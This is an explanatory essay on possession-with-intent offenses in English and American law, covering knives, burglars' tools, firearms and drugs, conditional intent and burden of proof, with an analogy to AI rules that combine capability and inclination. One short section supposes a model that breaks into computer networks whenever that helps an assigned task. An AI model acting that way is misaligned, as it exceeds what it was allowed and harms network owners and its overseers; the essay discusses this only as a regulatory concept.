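# Possession-with-intent offenses and AI rules that combine capability with harmful inclination

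## What possession-with-intent offenses are

A possession-with-intent offense is the crime of possessing something with the intent to use it for a harmful purpose. A person commits the crime even if they never carry out that purpose. Possessing drugs with intent to supply them is a familiar example, and legislatures have written similar offenses for firearms, knives and burglars' tools. Lawyers call the harmful purpose an ulterior or further intent, and the part of the offense that requires it is the purpose element. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) are similar in that they apply only to a system that has both a dangerous ability and a tendency to use it harmfully.

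Possession-with-intent offenses fall between laws that ban having a thing at all and laws that punish harm done with it. English law now has a rule of each kind for an ordinary kitchen knife.

### One knife under three rules

Suppose a man buys a kitchen knife on Monday and puts it in a drawer at home. On Wednesday, after a quarrel, he decides to attack a neighbor with it. On Friday he puts the knife in his coat, walks to the neighbor's street and slashes the neighbor's arm.

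The ban on carrying knives first applies to the man on Friday, when he steps into the street. Under section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person may not have a bladed article in a public place without good reason or lawful authority. Prosecutors only have to prove that the article had a blade, that the place was public and that the man knew he had it with him. They need no evidence about the neighbor or about what he was planning. If he had a good reason, such as being a chef on his way to work, he has to prove it. This makes the ban easy to enforce but also broad, since someone who takes a knife to a picnic and then leaves it in a coat pocket for a month may commit the same offense. The ban does not apply in his home, so the man could spend weeks at his kitchen table planning the attack without breaking it.

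The law on wounding and threatening applies later still. For a wounding charge under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, English courts require a break through the whole skin, so even severe bruising does not qualify. A charge of threatening someone with a blade requires a threat but no injury. In both cases there is usually a victim who can testify, which makes the evidence stronger than it would have been earlier, but the victim has already been frightened or injured.

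A new offense covers the days in between. Section 28 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a section 139AB to the 1988 Act, for England and Wales. A person commits the offense by possessing a bladed article or offensive weapon and intending, by means of it, to do any of the following:

- use unlawful violence against someone;
- make someone believe that they or another person will suffer unlawful violence;
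- cause serious unlawful damage to property;
- enable another person to do any of these things.

The man in the example commits this offense on Wednesday, when he makes up his mind, although the knife is still in the drawer. Police do not have to wait for him to go outside. But the offense is much harder to prove than a breach of the carrying ban, because only his purpose distinguishes his knife from any other kitchen knife.

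The phrase "by means thereof" ties the purpose to the weapon, so the offense doesn't cover a man who owns a kitchen knife and plans to punch his neighbor. It does cover someone who plans to wave the knife during a robbery without cutting anyone, because frightening people is one of the prohibited purposes. It also covers someone who stores machetes for a gang and has no plan to use them personally. A kitchen knife qualifies simply because it has a blade. An object without a blade has to meet the definition of an offensive weapon, which depends partly on its design and partly on what the holder intends to do with it.

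The maximum sentence is seven years' imprisonment, compared with four years for carrying a knife in public or threatening someone with one there, and five for unlawful wounding, which does not require an intention to do serious harm. A man whom police stop on his way to a planned stabbing can therefore face a higher maximum than a man who recklessly cuts someone in a scuffle, though wounding with intent to do serious harm still carries life. Parliament also added the new offense to the list that triggers minimum sentences for repeat weapon offenders, and withheld the statutory defense for victims of slavery and trafficking whose exploiters compel them to offend.

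### The gap the offense fills

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, said in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), which became the Act, that the new offense "bridges the gap" between possessing a knife in public and using it to threaten or harm someone. The ministry had in mind people who equip themselves for violence but are stopped by police before they can attack. At that stage the Bill set the maximum sentence at four years.

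The gap that the new offense fills was fairly narrow in public but much wider in private. Police could already arrest someone for carrying a knife in public, and they recorded 27,945 offenses of possessing a bladed article in the year to September 2024. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 also covered anyone who carried an article in public intending to injure someone with it. In public, then, the new offense mainly adds a higher sentence and a longer list of forbidden purposes. But keeping a legal kitchen knife at home was no offense, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The new offense also applies in private, which Datalaw, a company that trains lawyers, lists among the points that practitioners need to know.

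The law of attempt did not fill the gap either. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person attempts a crime only by doing something "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man with no connection to a school had gone into its boys' toilets, and police found his rucksack nearby with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape inside. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he had never approached or spoken to a pupil and so had only got ready to commit the crime. An offense built on possession and purpose avoids this difficulty because it punishes the preparation itself.

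The *Crime and Policing Bill* factsheet also describes a separate power that requires much less proof. Police who are lawfully on private property, for example with a search warrant, may seize a knife if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is likely to use it in connection with unlawful violence. They must leave a written record, and the owner can ask a magistrates' court to order the knife's return. Suspicion is enough for seizure, but the owner loses only the knife. Across the two measures, the legislature matches the severity of the consequence to the strength of the evidence. Even so, a number of respondents to the Home Office's 2023 consultation raised concerns about how police would use the seizure power, although most of the 2,544 responses supported the measures overall.

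The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, but the knife offense in section 28 did not come into force that day. Under section 255, most of the Act's provisions, including section 28, start only on a day that the Secretary of State appoints by regulations. One group of provisions started on 29 June 2026, but in July the official text still marked section 28 as "prospective", which means that prosecutors could not yet charge anyone under it. Ministers made a fourth set of commencement regulations in October, so anyone with a live case would need to check whether section 28 is now in force.

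### Related offenses

An offense this new has little or no case law of its own, so most of what lawyers know about possession with intent comes from older statutes. Section 5(3) of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 covers possessing a controlled drug with intent to supply it unlawfully. The equivalent federal provision in the United States is 21 U.S.C. 841(a)(1). Section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offense, called "going equipped", to have an article for use in burglary or theft when away from home. Section 16 of the Firearms Act 1968 covers possessing a firearm or ammunition with intent to endanger life.

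| Statute | Thing possessed | Purpose required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice Act 1988, s 139AB | Bladed article or offensive weapon | Violence, causing fear of violence, serious property damage, or enabling another person to do these | 7 years |
| Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, s 5(3) | Controlled drug | Unlawful supply to another person | Life for Class A drugs such as heroin; 14 years for Classes B and C |
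| 21 U.S.C. 841(a)(1) | Controlled substance | Manufacturing, distributing or dispensing it | Varies with the drug and the quantity, up to life |
| Theft Act 1968, s 25 | Any article, away from home | Use in burglary or theft | 3 years |
| Firearms Act 1968, s 16 | Firearm or ammunition | Endangering life, or enabling another person to do so | Life |

The effect of the purpose element varies between rows. Possessing heroin is already a crime in Britain, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and an intention to supply it raises the maximum to life. Owning a screwdriver is not an offense, and carrying one in the street is a crime under the Theft Act only if the person has the prohibited purpose. The Theft Act offense covers the widest range of objects, but Parliament limited it with a low maximum sentence and an exemption for things a person keeps at home.

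The wording of the purpose element also varies. The firearms offense uses the same "by means thereof" formula as the new knife offense and also covers enabling another person. The Theft Act does not mention intent and instead requires that the person had the article "for use" in a burglary or theft. The purpose in the British drugs offense is supply, with or without payment, so it covers someone who means to share pills with friends. It applies even to a person who holds the drug lawfully, so a pharmacist who plans to pass stock to a dealer commits the offense while the stock is still on the shelf.

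### Possession, intent and the burden of proof

Possession means knowingly having a thing in one's custody or under one's control. A person can possess a knife without owning it, for example by borrowing it, and two people who share a flat can both possess the same knife. The man in the example still possesses the knife in his kitchen drawer while he is at work across town, but he does not have it "with him", the narrower phrase in the carrying ban. If someone slips a knife into a stranger's bag, the stranger does not possess it until they learn it is there.

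Possession-with-intent offenses require two mental states that are easy to confuse. The first is the knowledge that makes having a thing count as possession, and it concerns the present. The second is intent, which in its plainest sense means aiming at a result, and it concerns something the person has not yet done and may never do. Suppose a man knows that there is a knife in his drawer and that a knife can kill. He possesses the knife and understands the danger, but he commits no offense under section 139AB unless he also means to use it in one of the ways the section forbids. Carelessness about what might happen is not enough. Harder questions arise when the plan depends on events, as when someone keeps a gun to use only if challenged, which lawyers call conditional intent.

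The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact. In English and American criminal trials, the prosecution normally bears this burden and must prove every element of the offense to a very high standard. English judges tell jurors they must be sure, and American judges speak of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The accused need not explain anything. If jurors think the man probably planned to attack his neighbor, but accept that he might have bought the knife to cook with, they must acquit him. The chef who has to prove a good reason for carrying a knife bears what lawyers call a reverse burden, an exception to the general rule. Where a legislature places the burden can matter as much as how it defines the purpose, because the purpose is usually the hardest element to prove.

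### Capability, inclination and red lines

For AI, the corresponding terms are capability and inclination. Both describe a model, the trained system that produces an AI product's output. A model's capability is what it can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, for example when testers give it good tools, many attempts and extra training on the task. A model that can break into computer networks has that capability even if it refuses every request to do so. Inclination, which researchers usually call "propensity", is how likely a model is to act in a given way when it is able to and has the opportunity. Two models might be equally good at breaking into networks, but one might do it whenever a break-in helped finish an assigned task, while the other almost never did.

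A red line is a limit on AI that developers must not cross, whatever the benefit. Governments could draw one around a capability alone, much as the carrying ban applies to having a knife in certain places, regardless of what the carrier plans. They could also draw one around harmful acts, as the law on wounding does. A rule that applies only when an AI has both a dangerous capability and a harmful inclination resembles a possession-with-intent offense, because it permits the capability when nothing suggests harmful use but still allows regulators to step in before the harm happens.

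## What the purpose element requires and what it is for

The resemblance between possession-with-intent offenses and a two-part rule for AI depends on what counts as a harmful purpose. Criminal courts use the word "purpose" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They have worked out its limits largely in appeals by people with guns, robbery kits and fraud equipment, many of whom could not deny possession and argued instead about what they had the items for.

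### Aiming at harm and expecting it

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures to adapt. The Code ranks states of mind. A person acts purposely toward a result if causing it is his "conscious object", knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain, and recklessly if he consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. In the Code "with intent" means purposely, so possession with intent requires the highest of these levels.

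Suppose a woman lets her cousin hide a pistol under her floorboards for a weekly fee. If she thinks he might shoot someone with it, she is reckless, and if she has no doubt that he will, she acts knowingly. Under the Code's definitions, she still lacks the purpose of endangering life if she only wants the money. She may well have broken other firearms laws, but the graver offense would require proof that she wanted the gun kept there for use in a shooting.

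English law draws this line less sharply. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that jurors may, but need not, find intention where the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain. Stark (2013), in *It's Only Words*, criticizes English judges for giving words like "intention" different meanings in different offenses, because citizens cannot then tell what the law forbids. He also points out that *Woollin* made an earlier ruling on attempts less clear. That ruling had treated foresight only as evidence of intention. This leaves some doubt about the woman with the floorboards if she is certain of her cousin's plans. If she only fears what he might do, she does not intend it in either country.

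A few statutes require less than proof of a purpose. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which carries up to 15 years in prison, applies to anyone who possesses an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The accused can answer that he had no such purpose, but the prosecution does not have to prove at the outset that he did. Simon (2015), in *Preventive Terrorism Offences*, objects that arousing suspicion is not wrong in itself. It could be wrong only if people owed each other a duty not to look dangerous, and then anyone with rope, fertilizer or a car might have to explain why they had it.

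### A purpose that looks forward

The person must have the purpose while possessing the object. If the man with the kitchen knife throws it in a river on Tuesday and decides on Wednesday to attack his neighbor, he commits no possession offense because he no longer has the knife. The purpose must also concern a future act. If an attacker still has the knife after a stabbing only because he has not yet disposed of it, the knife is evidence of the stabbing, but keeping it is not a new possession-with-intent offense.

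*Regina v Ellames* (1974) established that the English offense of going equipped requires an intended future use. On 13 April 1973, Ellames had with him articles that robbers had used in an armed robbery earlier that day. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough. On appeal, the prosecution argued that the words "for use" in the Theft Act described the article, as in "a bag for use in robberies", so it did not matter whether the robbery was past or future. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It read the words as "with the intention that they will be used", and nobody can intend to use something in the past. The phrase "in connection with" extends the offense to articles for preparing a burglary or escaping after one, but the burglary must still be in the future.

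The same mistake recurred almost forty years later in *R v Sakalouskas* (2013). A young man had opened two bank accounts with false identity documents and run up the overdrafts on £1,471 worth of fuel, which he pumped into a 25-liter can in the boot of his car. Police found the can more than nine months after he opened the second account. Prosecutors charged him with possessing an article for use in fraud, an offense whose wording closely follows the Theft Act, and argued that the date of the fraud did not matter. The judge agreed and asked the jury whether the man had the can because of his involvement in a fraud. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because nobody had told the jurors that they could convict only if he intended the can for use in a future fraud. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, an innocent person who knowingly kept something a fraudster had once used would commit the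 offense.

### No chosen victim, and someone else's hands

A thief can go equipped before he has picked a house. *Ellames* also settled that a general intention to use the article for some burglary or theft is enough, because the statute's wording is "any burglary or theft". The rule matters in practice because police often stop people who are still looking for a target. A man who walks around at night with a jimmy, trying to spot an unlocked window, has not yet attempted a burglary, but his general plan is enough intention for this offense. Someone who carries a screwdriver but has never decided whether he would break in with it lacks the required intention.

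The holder also does not have to be the one who will use the thing. *Ellames* accepted an intention that someone else should use it, and section 16 of the Firearms Act 1968 expressly includes enabling another person to endanger life. In *R v Smith* (2014), police found a loaded revolver in a rucksack and matching cartridges in a kitchen drawer in the south London flat where Smith lived alone. Smith blamed an acquaintance he would identify only as "Mr B", who he said had left the bag and then threatened him over it. The prosecution's main case was that Smith meant to endanger life himself, and its fallback was that he kept the gun so that Mr B could. Smith's lawyer argued that the jurors all had to agree on one version. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because section 16 creates one offense and the identity of the intended shooter concerns only how life would be endangered. The jury could therefore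 convict even if six jurors believed each version. Requiring agreement would have helped any defendant who could create doubt about whose gun it was.

In drugs cases, the meaning of "supply" widens the purpose element further. A man told police that the cannabis in his car belonged to a friend who would collect it. In *R v Maginnis* (1987) the House of Lords held that handing it back would be supplying it, so a person who looks after drugs for a dealer and intends to return them has the purpose that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires.

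People can share possession of drugs without sharing a purpose. Two flatmates may both possess the bag of pills in their kitchen when only one plans to sell any. In *R v Downes* (1984) the Court of Appeal held that knowing about a fellow holder's intention to supply is not enough. The prosecution must show that the accused also had the intention, or had joined in a common venture to supply. The flatmate who did neither is therefore guilty only of simple possession.

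### Plans that depend on events

People who carry guns rarely plan to fire them at a set time, and many would prefer not to fire them at all. A law that required a definite plan to shoot would not cover a man who intends to use his gun only if a rival turns up or the police corner him.

In *R v Bentham* (1973), the English Court of Appeal decided that Parliament aimed section 16 at anyone who keeps a gun ready to endanger life "if and when occasion arises". The intention can therefore be conditional. In *R v Spence* (2009), officers had seen Spence behaving nervously outside a pub near Deptford, in London, at about one in the morning. Shortly afterwards, a loaded gun came out of the window of the car he was in. The judgment mentions no intended victim. Following *Bentham*, the Court of Appeal held that a jury could infer, from the state of the gun and where he had it, that he meant to use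 it or let somebody else use it if the occasion arose.

The leading American decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999), concerned carjacking, but that offense's purpose element works the same way. The statute required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm" but did not require actual harm. Holloway and an armed accomplice followed drivers until they parked, and the accomplice demanded their keys at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that they planned to hurt nobody, but that he would have fired if a driver had given him a "hard time". All the drivers gave up their cars, and the only violence was a punch in the face. The Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens reasoned that intent is judged at the moment of the demand, and that a robber who has decided by then to shoot a driver who refuses has the required intent, whatever the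 driver does next. He added that a stricter reading would exclude most of the carjackings that Congress wanted to punish.

Stevens relied on *People v. Connors* (1912), in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped work. The worker complied, but the Illinois courts still convicted the organizer of assault with intent to kill. A person who intends to kill unless the victim meets a demand still has criminal intent if he has no right to make that demand. But a carjacker who threatens a driver with a gun he would never fire does not intend to harm him, so the prosecution must prove that the carjacker would at least have tried to harm the driver if that had been necessary to take the car.

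Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Holloway*, thought that treating conditional intent as intent abused the English language. A man with a seriously ill friend does not say that he "intends" to go to the funeral next week. In Scalia's most telling example, someone buys cocaine for his own use, tells his worried wife that they could always resell it in an emergency, and then consumes all of it. If conditional intent is enough, Scalia argued, he has possessed the drug with intent to distribute it, a far graver crime than possession. Whether he had even a conditional intention depends on what he meant by the remark. He had one if he had decided to sell the cocaine should the rent fall due, but not if he was soothing his wife with a possibility he had never seriously considered. Jurors who hear only the remark may struggle to tell which is true, and Scalia predicted that prosecutors would exploit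 the doubt in plea bargaining. *Holloway* does not settle the question for drug offenses, because the majority interpreted one statute and left others for later cases.

Under section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose is generally enough "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law that defines the offense. Hawaii's legislature enacted nearly the same words, and the official commentary in the *2023 Hawaii Revised Statutes* gives one example that falls within the exception and one that does not. The government's brief to the Supreme Court in *Holloway v. U.S.*, by Waxman, Robinson and colleagues, gives more examples.

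| The plan and its condition | Purpose element met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steal from a building, but only if it is empty | Yes | The owner loses the goods either way |
| Shoot a driver, but only if he refuses to hand over his car | Yes | Losing the car to a threat is the very thing the law targets |
| Take someone's property and return it only if a dying aunt leaves the taker a fortune | Yes | The inheritance would not make the taking harmless |
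| Take property and keep it only if it turns out to be the taker's own | No | Keeping one's own property wrongs nobody |
| Have sex with another adult, but only if she consents | No | Consent removes the evil that the law of rape targets |

In possession cases the exception matters most for self-defense. A shopkeeper who keeps a bat under the counter in case robbers attack her has a conditional plan to hit someone, but the condition would make the blow lawful. In *R v Georgiades* (1989), a man had raised a loaded shotgun because, he said, he took police officers for attackers. The Court of Appeal quashed his section 16 conviction because the judge should have let the jury consider whether he meant to endanger life only in lawful self-defense. The new knife offense includes the exception in its text by requiring an intention to use *unlawful* violence.

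Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticized the *Model Penal Code* for equating conditional plans with firm ones. The criticism is persuasive when the condition is unlikely to be met. Someone who would use a gun only if a civil war broke out poses far less danger than someone who would use it if a customer argued, yet both satisfy the purpose element under the Code's wording.

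### Intentions and dispositions

Conditional intent brings courts close to punishing a disposition, which they usually refuse to do. When a court finds that a carjacker would have shot a driver who resisted, it is describing what he would have done in circumstances that never arose. A man with a violent temper can be described in the same way.

The difference is that an intention is a present aim. The person has settled on it, it guides what he does next, and he can drop it by deciding otherwise. A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways. He may not know that he has it, and he usually cannot get rid of it by making a decision. A man who owns a kitchen knife and lashes out whenever he is drunk has a dangerous disposition, and he may be more dangerous than a timid man with a detailed plan to stab his neighbor. Only the timid man commits the offense. (The "inclination" that researchers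 try to measure in AI models is a disposition on this definition.)

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962) explains much of the resistance to punishing people for their condition or tendencies. California made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. Two Los Angeles police officers testified that Robinson had needle marks and scabs on his arms and had admitted using drugs. One said he was neither under the influence nor in withdrawal when examined. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him for using narcotics in the city, or simply for having the "status" of an addict there, an offense that continued until he reformed. The Court reversed his conviction six to two, and five of the six justices held that imprisoning someone for that status is cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Stewart compared addiction to an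 illness and wrote that even one day in prison would be cruel for "the 'crime' of having a common cold".

Justice Harlan, the sixth vote, agreed with the result for a reason that bears more directly on purpose. He would not hold that states must treat addiction as an illness, or that punishing addicts is cruel and unusual. But he thought addiction alone amounted to no more than "a compelling propensity to use narcotics", so convicting Robinson for it meant punishing "a bare desire to commit a criminal act". Justice Clark, in dissent, asked why possession should be any different. He argued that buying or holding drugs harms nobody in itself, and that states punish it because it threatens harm, as addiction does.

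Clark's challenge has a good answer, though it depends on what possession involves. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession counts as an act only if the holder knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. He could have refused it or thrown it away. The purpose that the law adds is something else he could have given up the same day. An addict cannot give up an addiction that way, and a person with a foul temper can at best work on it. *Robinson* held that the Constitution bars convicting someone for being addicted alone, though Stewart accepted that a state might order compulsory treatment, even with involuntary confinement.

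The contrast is imperfect. The drafters of the Code's provision on attempts, in commentary that *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes, wrote that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". They treated an attempt as a sign of how dangerous the person was. But even they required conduct and a criminal purpose before anyone could infer a disposition that justified punishment. Later courts have also kept *Robinson* narrow. *Can we punish for the acts of addiction?* (1970) argued that *Robinson* should protect an addict who possesses the drug he is addicted to, but conceded that most state courts had refused to extend it beyond the status itself. The Supreme Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for being drunk in public in *Powell v. Texas* (1968), and in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) it allowed a city to punish homeless people for camping outdoors. Legislatures may thus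 punish conduct that results from a condition, and they have wide freedom to choose which conduct.

### Why a purpose makes early punishment fairer

Possession offenses are hard to reconcile with the ordinary principles of criminal law, because possession is a state of affairs rather than an act and the harm legislators want to prevent is usually remote. In a 2011 article, the Oxford criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth argued that many possession offenses aimed at the risk of serious harm are unfair. He made exceptions for offenses that require proof of a further intent and for those that punish a failure to keep a dangerous object safely.

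One of Ashworth's main concerns is fault. For simple possession, the prosecution may have to prove little more than that the holder knew about the object and controlled it. English courts have convicted people of firearms offenses who thought the gun was an antique they could lawfully own. In the 1970s they might have received a moderate fine. Since 2004, many such offenses have carried a minimum of five years in prison unless there are exceptional circumstances, so someone who made a mistake can receive a sentence fit for a gangster. His other main concern is that these offenses reach too far back from the harm. A gun in a cupboard leads to a shooting only if the holder or somebody else makes at least one more decision, which may never happen.

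Requiring a further purpose helps with both problems. Simon explains why with the example of bleach. Buying it is innocent, but buying it to make a bomb for a terrorist attack is not, and the only difference is the buyer's intention. In most crimes, the conduct is wrong and the state of mind shows whether to blame the person for it. Here the state of mind is also what makes the conduct wrong, so an offense that leaves it out will catch people who have done nothing wrong.

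The purpose also ties the holder to the later harm. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, in work that Simon applies to terrorism offenses, start from the idea that people answer for their own choices. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs someone, the customer is to blame. Simester and von Hirsch hold a person responsible for someone else's later crime only if he has "normative involvement" in it, meaning that he has in some way endorsed or underwritten the other's choice. A gang member who stores machetes so that others can attack people with them has done that, but the shopkeeper has not. A holder who plans to commit the crime himself has already endorsed it.

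Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, reaches a similar position by reasoning from attempts. He argues that offenses of this kind are criminal only because of their relation to some primary harm, such as a killing. An attempt already requires intention, so Simon concludes that offenses which begin earlier need it even more. Douglas Husak, an American legal philosopher, requires more than intention. He wants the prohibited conduct to be close enough to the harm, and he wants a law against creating risk to address a substantial risk and actually reduce it. Simon observes that it would be strange to arrest a terrorist for putting on his socks in the morning because he plans a bombing next year. Petter Asp, a Swedish criminal lawyer, has argued that an ulterior purpose does not always justify offenses of this kind. On these views the purpose is necessary, but the thing possessed must also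 help justify the offense.

### Punishing thoughts, changes of mind and easy charges

Critics say that these offenses punish thoughts. The usual reply is that the offender must also possess the object. This works well for a bomb, or for a burglar who has left home with a crowbar in his coat, because he has gone to some trouble. It works less well for a kitchen knife, which almost every adult already has. A man who decides to attack his neighbor with one commits the new knife offense without doing anything else. The Theft Act avoids this result by exempting things that a person keeps at home. In practice, prosecutors will need some outward sign of his decision as evidence, perhaps a message or a search for the neighbor's address, but the offense itself does not require one.

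People also change their minds, and Duff has argued that the law should leave would-be offenders some room to do so, out of respect for them as people who can still choose to desist. American law partly does this. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defense to someone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempted crime. The wording in H2O, a library of free legal casebooks, excludes people who stop because the risk of detection has grown or who are only waiting for a better time. In *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, Alexander and Kessler (1997) connect such defenses to the fact that almost every planner would drop his plan if some event he has not thought about occurred. For example, a man set on theft will take nothing if the safe is empty. They explain that the law can treat his present purpose as enough because in most states he can still renounce the crime.

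That reasoning does not apply in England, which has no general defense of renunciation. If the man puts the knife back in the drawer on Thursday and apologizes to his neighbor, he still committed an offense on Wednesday. A court could reduce his sentence, and a sensible prosecutor might not charge him, but both depend on discretion. A defense for people who give up the plan before police step in would have little downside, since they no longer pose the danger that justified the offense.

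The main practical objection is that prosecutors can use a possession charge as a convenient substitute for a charge they cannot prove. In 2001 William Stuntz, an American criminal law scholar, wrote that proving a burglary may be costly but "proving possession of burglars' tools will be much easier", and that the easier charge tends to produce more guilty pleas. In the same year Markus Dubber, another scholar of American criminal law, described possession as a central instrument of the war on crime. By his figures, possession offenses accounted for about a fifth of prison sentences in New York in 1998, and most of those involved drugs.

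Defenders of the purpose element can reply that it makes a possession charge hard to prove, and that Dubber's figures cover possession offenses in general, many of which require no plan to do anything with the drugs. That reply is only partly convincing, because possession of burglars' tools is itself a possession-with-intent offense and Stuntz still counted it as the easy option. Prosecutors can also use the heavier charge as a threat. A person with a bag of heroin who is charged with intent to supply has a strong reason to plead guilty to simple possession, even if a jury might have doubted the intent. England's new knife offense creates a similar temptation, because its maximum sentence is higher than the one for unlawful wounding. Whether prosecutors can take advantage depends largely on how much evidence of purpose courts demand.

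## How the nature of the thing held changes the proof required

How much evidence of purpose prosecutors need depends a good deal on the object. A man with a hammer in his bag probably carries it for work, so a court has to look elsewhere for signs that he planned to hurt someone. It is harder to find an innocent reason for carrying a knuckleduster. Legislatures have written this difference into the offenses. Prosecutors generally have less to prove about purpose as the object becomes more specialized or more dangerous, and for machine guns they don't have to prove any purpose.

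An object's specialized design is evidence of what its holder wants it for. Great danger is a reason not to wait for such evidence. Specialization and danger often go together, but not always. A sharpened comb has only one likely use but threatens one person at a time, while a vial of plague bacteria could start an epidemic but may belong to a vaccine researcher.

### Made, adapted or intended

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 makes it an offense to carry an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or reasonable excuse. The definition covers any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", and any other article that the carrier intends for that use. English judges treat articles made, adapted and intended for causing injury as three classes, and prosecutors have to prove different things for each.

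A knuckleduster belongs to the first class because it is made for hitting people. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused had it with him in public, but not that he planned to punch anyone. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Offensive weapons*, a chapter of their textbook on English criminal law, explain that he must then prove his authority or excuse on the balance of probabilities. Few excuses succeed, though a court accepted one from a male stripper who carried a truncheon as part of his costume. An Edinburgh taxi driver who kept a weighted length of rubber hose in case passengers attacked him did not have a valid excuse.

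A harmless second function does not stop an object from being a weapon by its nature. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Vasili* (2011), the defendant had a flick knife that was also a lighter, and her lawyer argued that an object made for two purposes could not be a weapon by its nature. The judges held that a flick knife is still a flick knife when it has a lighter attached. They relied on *R v Simpson* (1983), in which the court reasoned that flick knives are easy to hide and can be opened with almost no warning, and so "betray the purpose for which they were made".

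A comb falls into the second class if someone has ground its handle to a point. Aberdeen City Council's *Hair Comb with handle Sharpened to a Deadly Point* describes one that the city's museum dates to between 1960 and 1980 and classifies as weaponry. If police found a man carrying such a comb, prosecutors would have to prove that the alteration had made it a weapon. Once they had proved that, he would be in the same position as a man carrying a knuckleduster.

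Judges have disagreed about how much alteration is enough. One court held that unscrewing a pool cue to use the butt end might adapt it, while another held that taking the head off a pickaxe did not adapt the handle. It is also unsettled whether the person who altered the object must have meant to make a weapon. Ormerod and Laird argue that a milk bottle broken by accident is not "adapted", and that a person who picks it up has an offensive weapon only if he intends to injure someone with it.

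A hammer belongs to the third class, along with almost every other object. The Sentencing Council's *Knives and offensive weapons* lists hammers and baseball bats as weapons only if the carrier intends to use them that way. The prosecution must prove that the carrier intended to injure someone. Under the 1953 Act, planning to frighten someone by waving the hammer is not normally enough, although the new knife offense does cover a plan to cause fear. Courts have treated a drum of pepper as an offensive weapon, but the less likely an object is to cause injury, the more evidence of intention the prosecution needs.

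The timing of the intention also matters. In *Ohlson v Hylton* (1975), a carpenter in a fight at a London Underground station took a hammer from his case and immediately hit a man on the head. He was guilty of assault but not of carrying an offensive weapon, because he decided to use the hammer as a weapon only after the fight had started. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, pointed out that otherwise every assault with a weapon in a public place would also be a carrying offense. In *R v Kalinga* (2026), where one of two quarreling men struck with a crutch a second or two after a passer-by handed it to him, the Court of Appeal called the rule long established and clear. But a man who picked up a cricket bat and walked 30 meters to join a street fight did commit the offense, since he already meant to use the bat when he brought it into the street.

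Because the classes require different proof, Ormerod and Laird think that jurors must agree on which one applies. If six believe that the accused sharpened a tool into a weapon and six believe only that he meant to hit someone with it, he should go free. In *R v Smith*, by contrast, jurors could disagree about who was going to fire the gun because either version satisfied the same purpose element.

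### Burglars' tools

For burglars' tools, a special design usually helps to prove the criminal purpose, but the purpose must still be proved. Section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, headed *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, provides in subsection (3) that having an article made or adapted for burglary or theft "shall be evidence that he had it with him for such use". Suppose police stop two men, one with a set of skeleton keys and the other with a screwdriver. The jury may, but need not, infer the first man's purpose from the keys alone. Subsection (3) does not apply to the screwdriver, so prosecutors need other evidence of the second man's purpose, such as an attempt to force a window.

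Section 5.06 of the Model Penal Code takes a similar approach to crime in general. It punishes possessing an "instrument of crime" with the purpose of using it criminally. Anything specially made or adapted for criminal use qualifies. Something criminals commonly use, such as a crowbar, qualifies only if the circumstances do not rule out an unlawful purpose. In both cases, the prosecution must also prove that the holder planned to use the object for crime. The section presumes that purpose from carrying certain weapons, which raises separate problems of fairness. Objects that are neither specially made or adapted for crime nor commonly used in it fall outside the section, even if the holder has a criminal plan for them. The English weapons law is broader here, since any article can be an offensive weapon if the holder plans to injure someone with it.

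The Code drops the purpose element in section 5.07, which covers bombs, machine guns, metal knuckles and other implements for inflicting serious injury that have no common lawful purpose. Pennsylvania enacted a similar provision, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court confirmed in *Commonwealth v. Adams* (1976) that a person can violate it by possessing the weapon without intending to use it criminally.

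New York's burglars' tools statute covers articles "adapted, designed or commonly used" for break-ins or theft, held in circumstances that show an intent to use them for such a crime. In the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Borrero* (1970), a detective had watched a man pry at a car's vent window with a screwdriver that he later said he used for carpentry. In a companion case, an officer had seen a man push a wire coat hanger into the window of a parked car and leave when its occupants returned. The court held that screwdrivers and lengths of wire are not burglars' tools in themselves, and that having them does not justify presuming criminal intent. But it found the men's behavior enough evidence of intent in both cases, even though prosecutors had not directly proved that the cars belonged to someone else. When such behavior is missing, the charge fails, as in *People v. Watson* (2007),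 where a New York appeals court threw out a burglars' tools count because the evidence did not show that the accused meant to use his screwdrivers for burglary.

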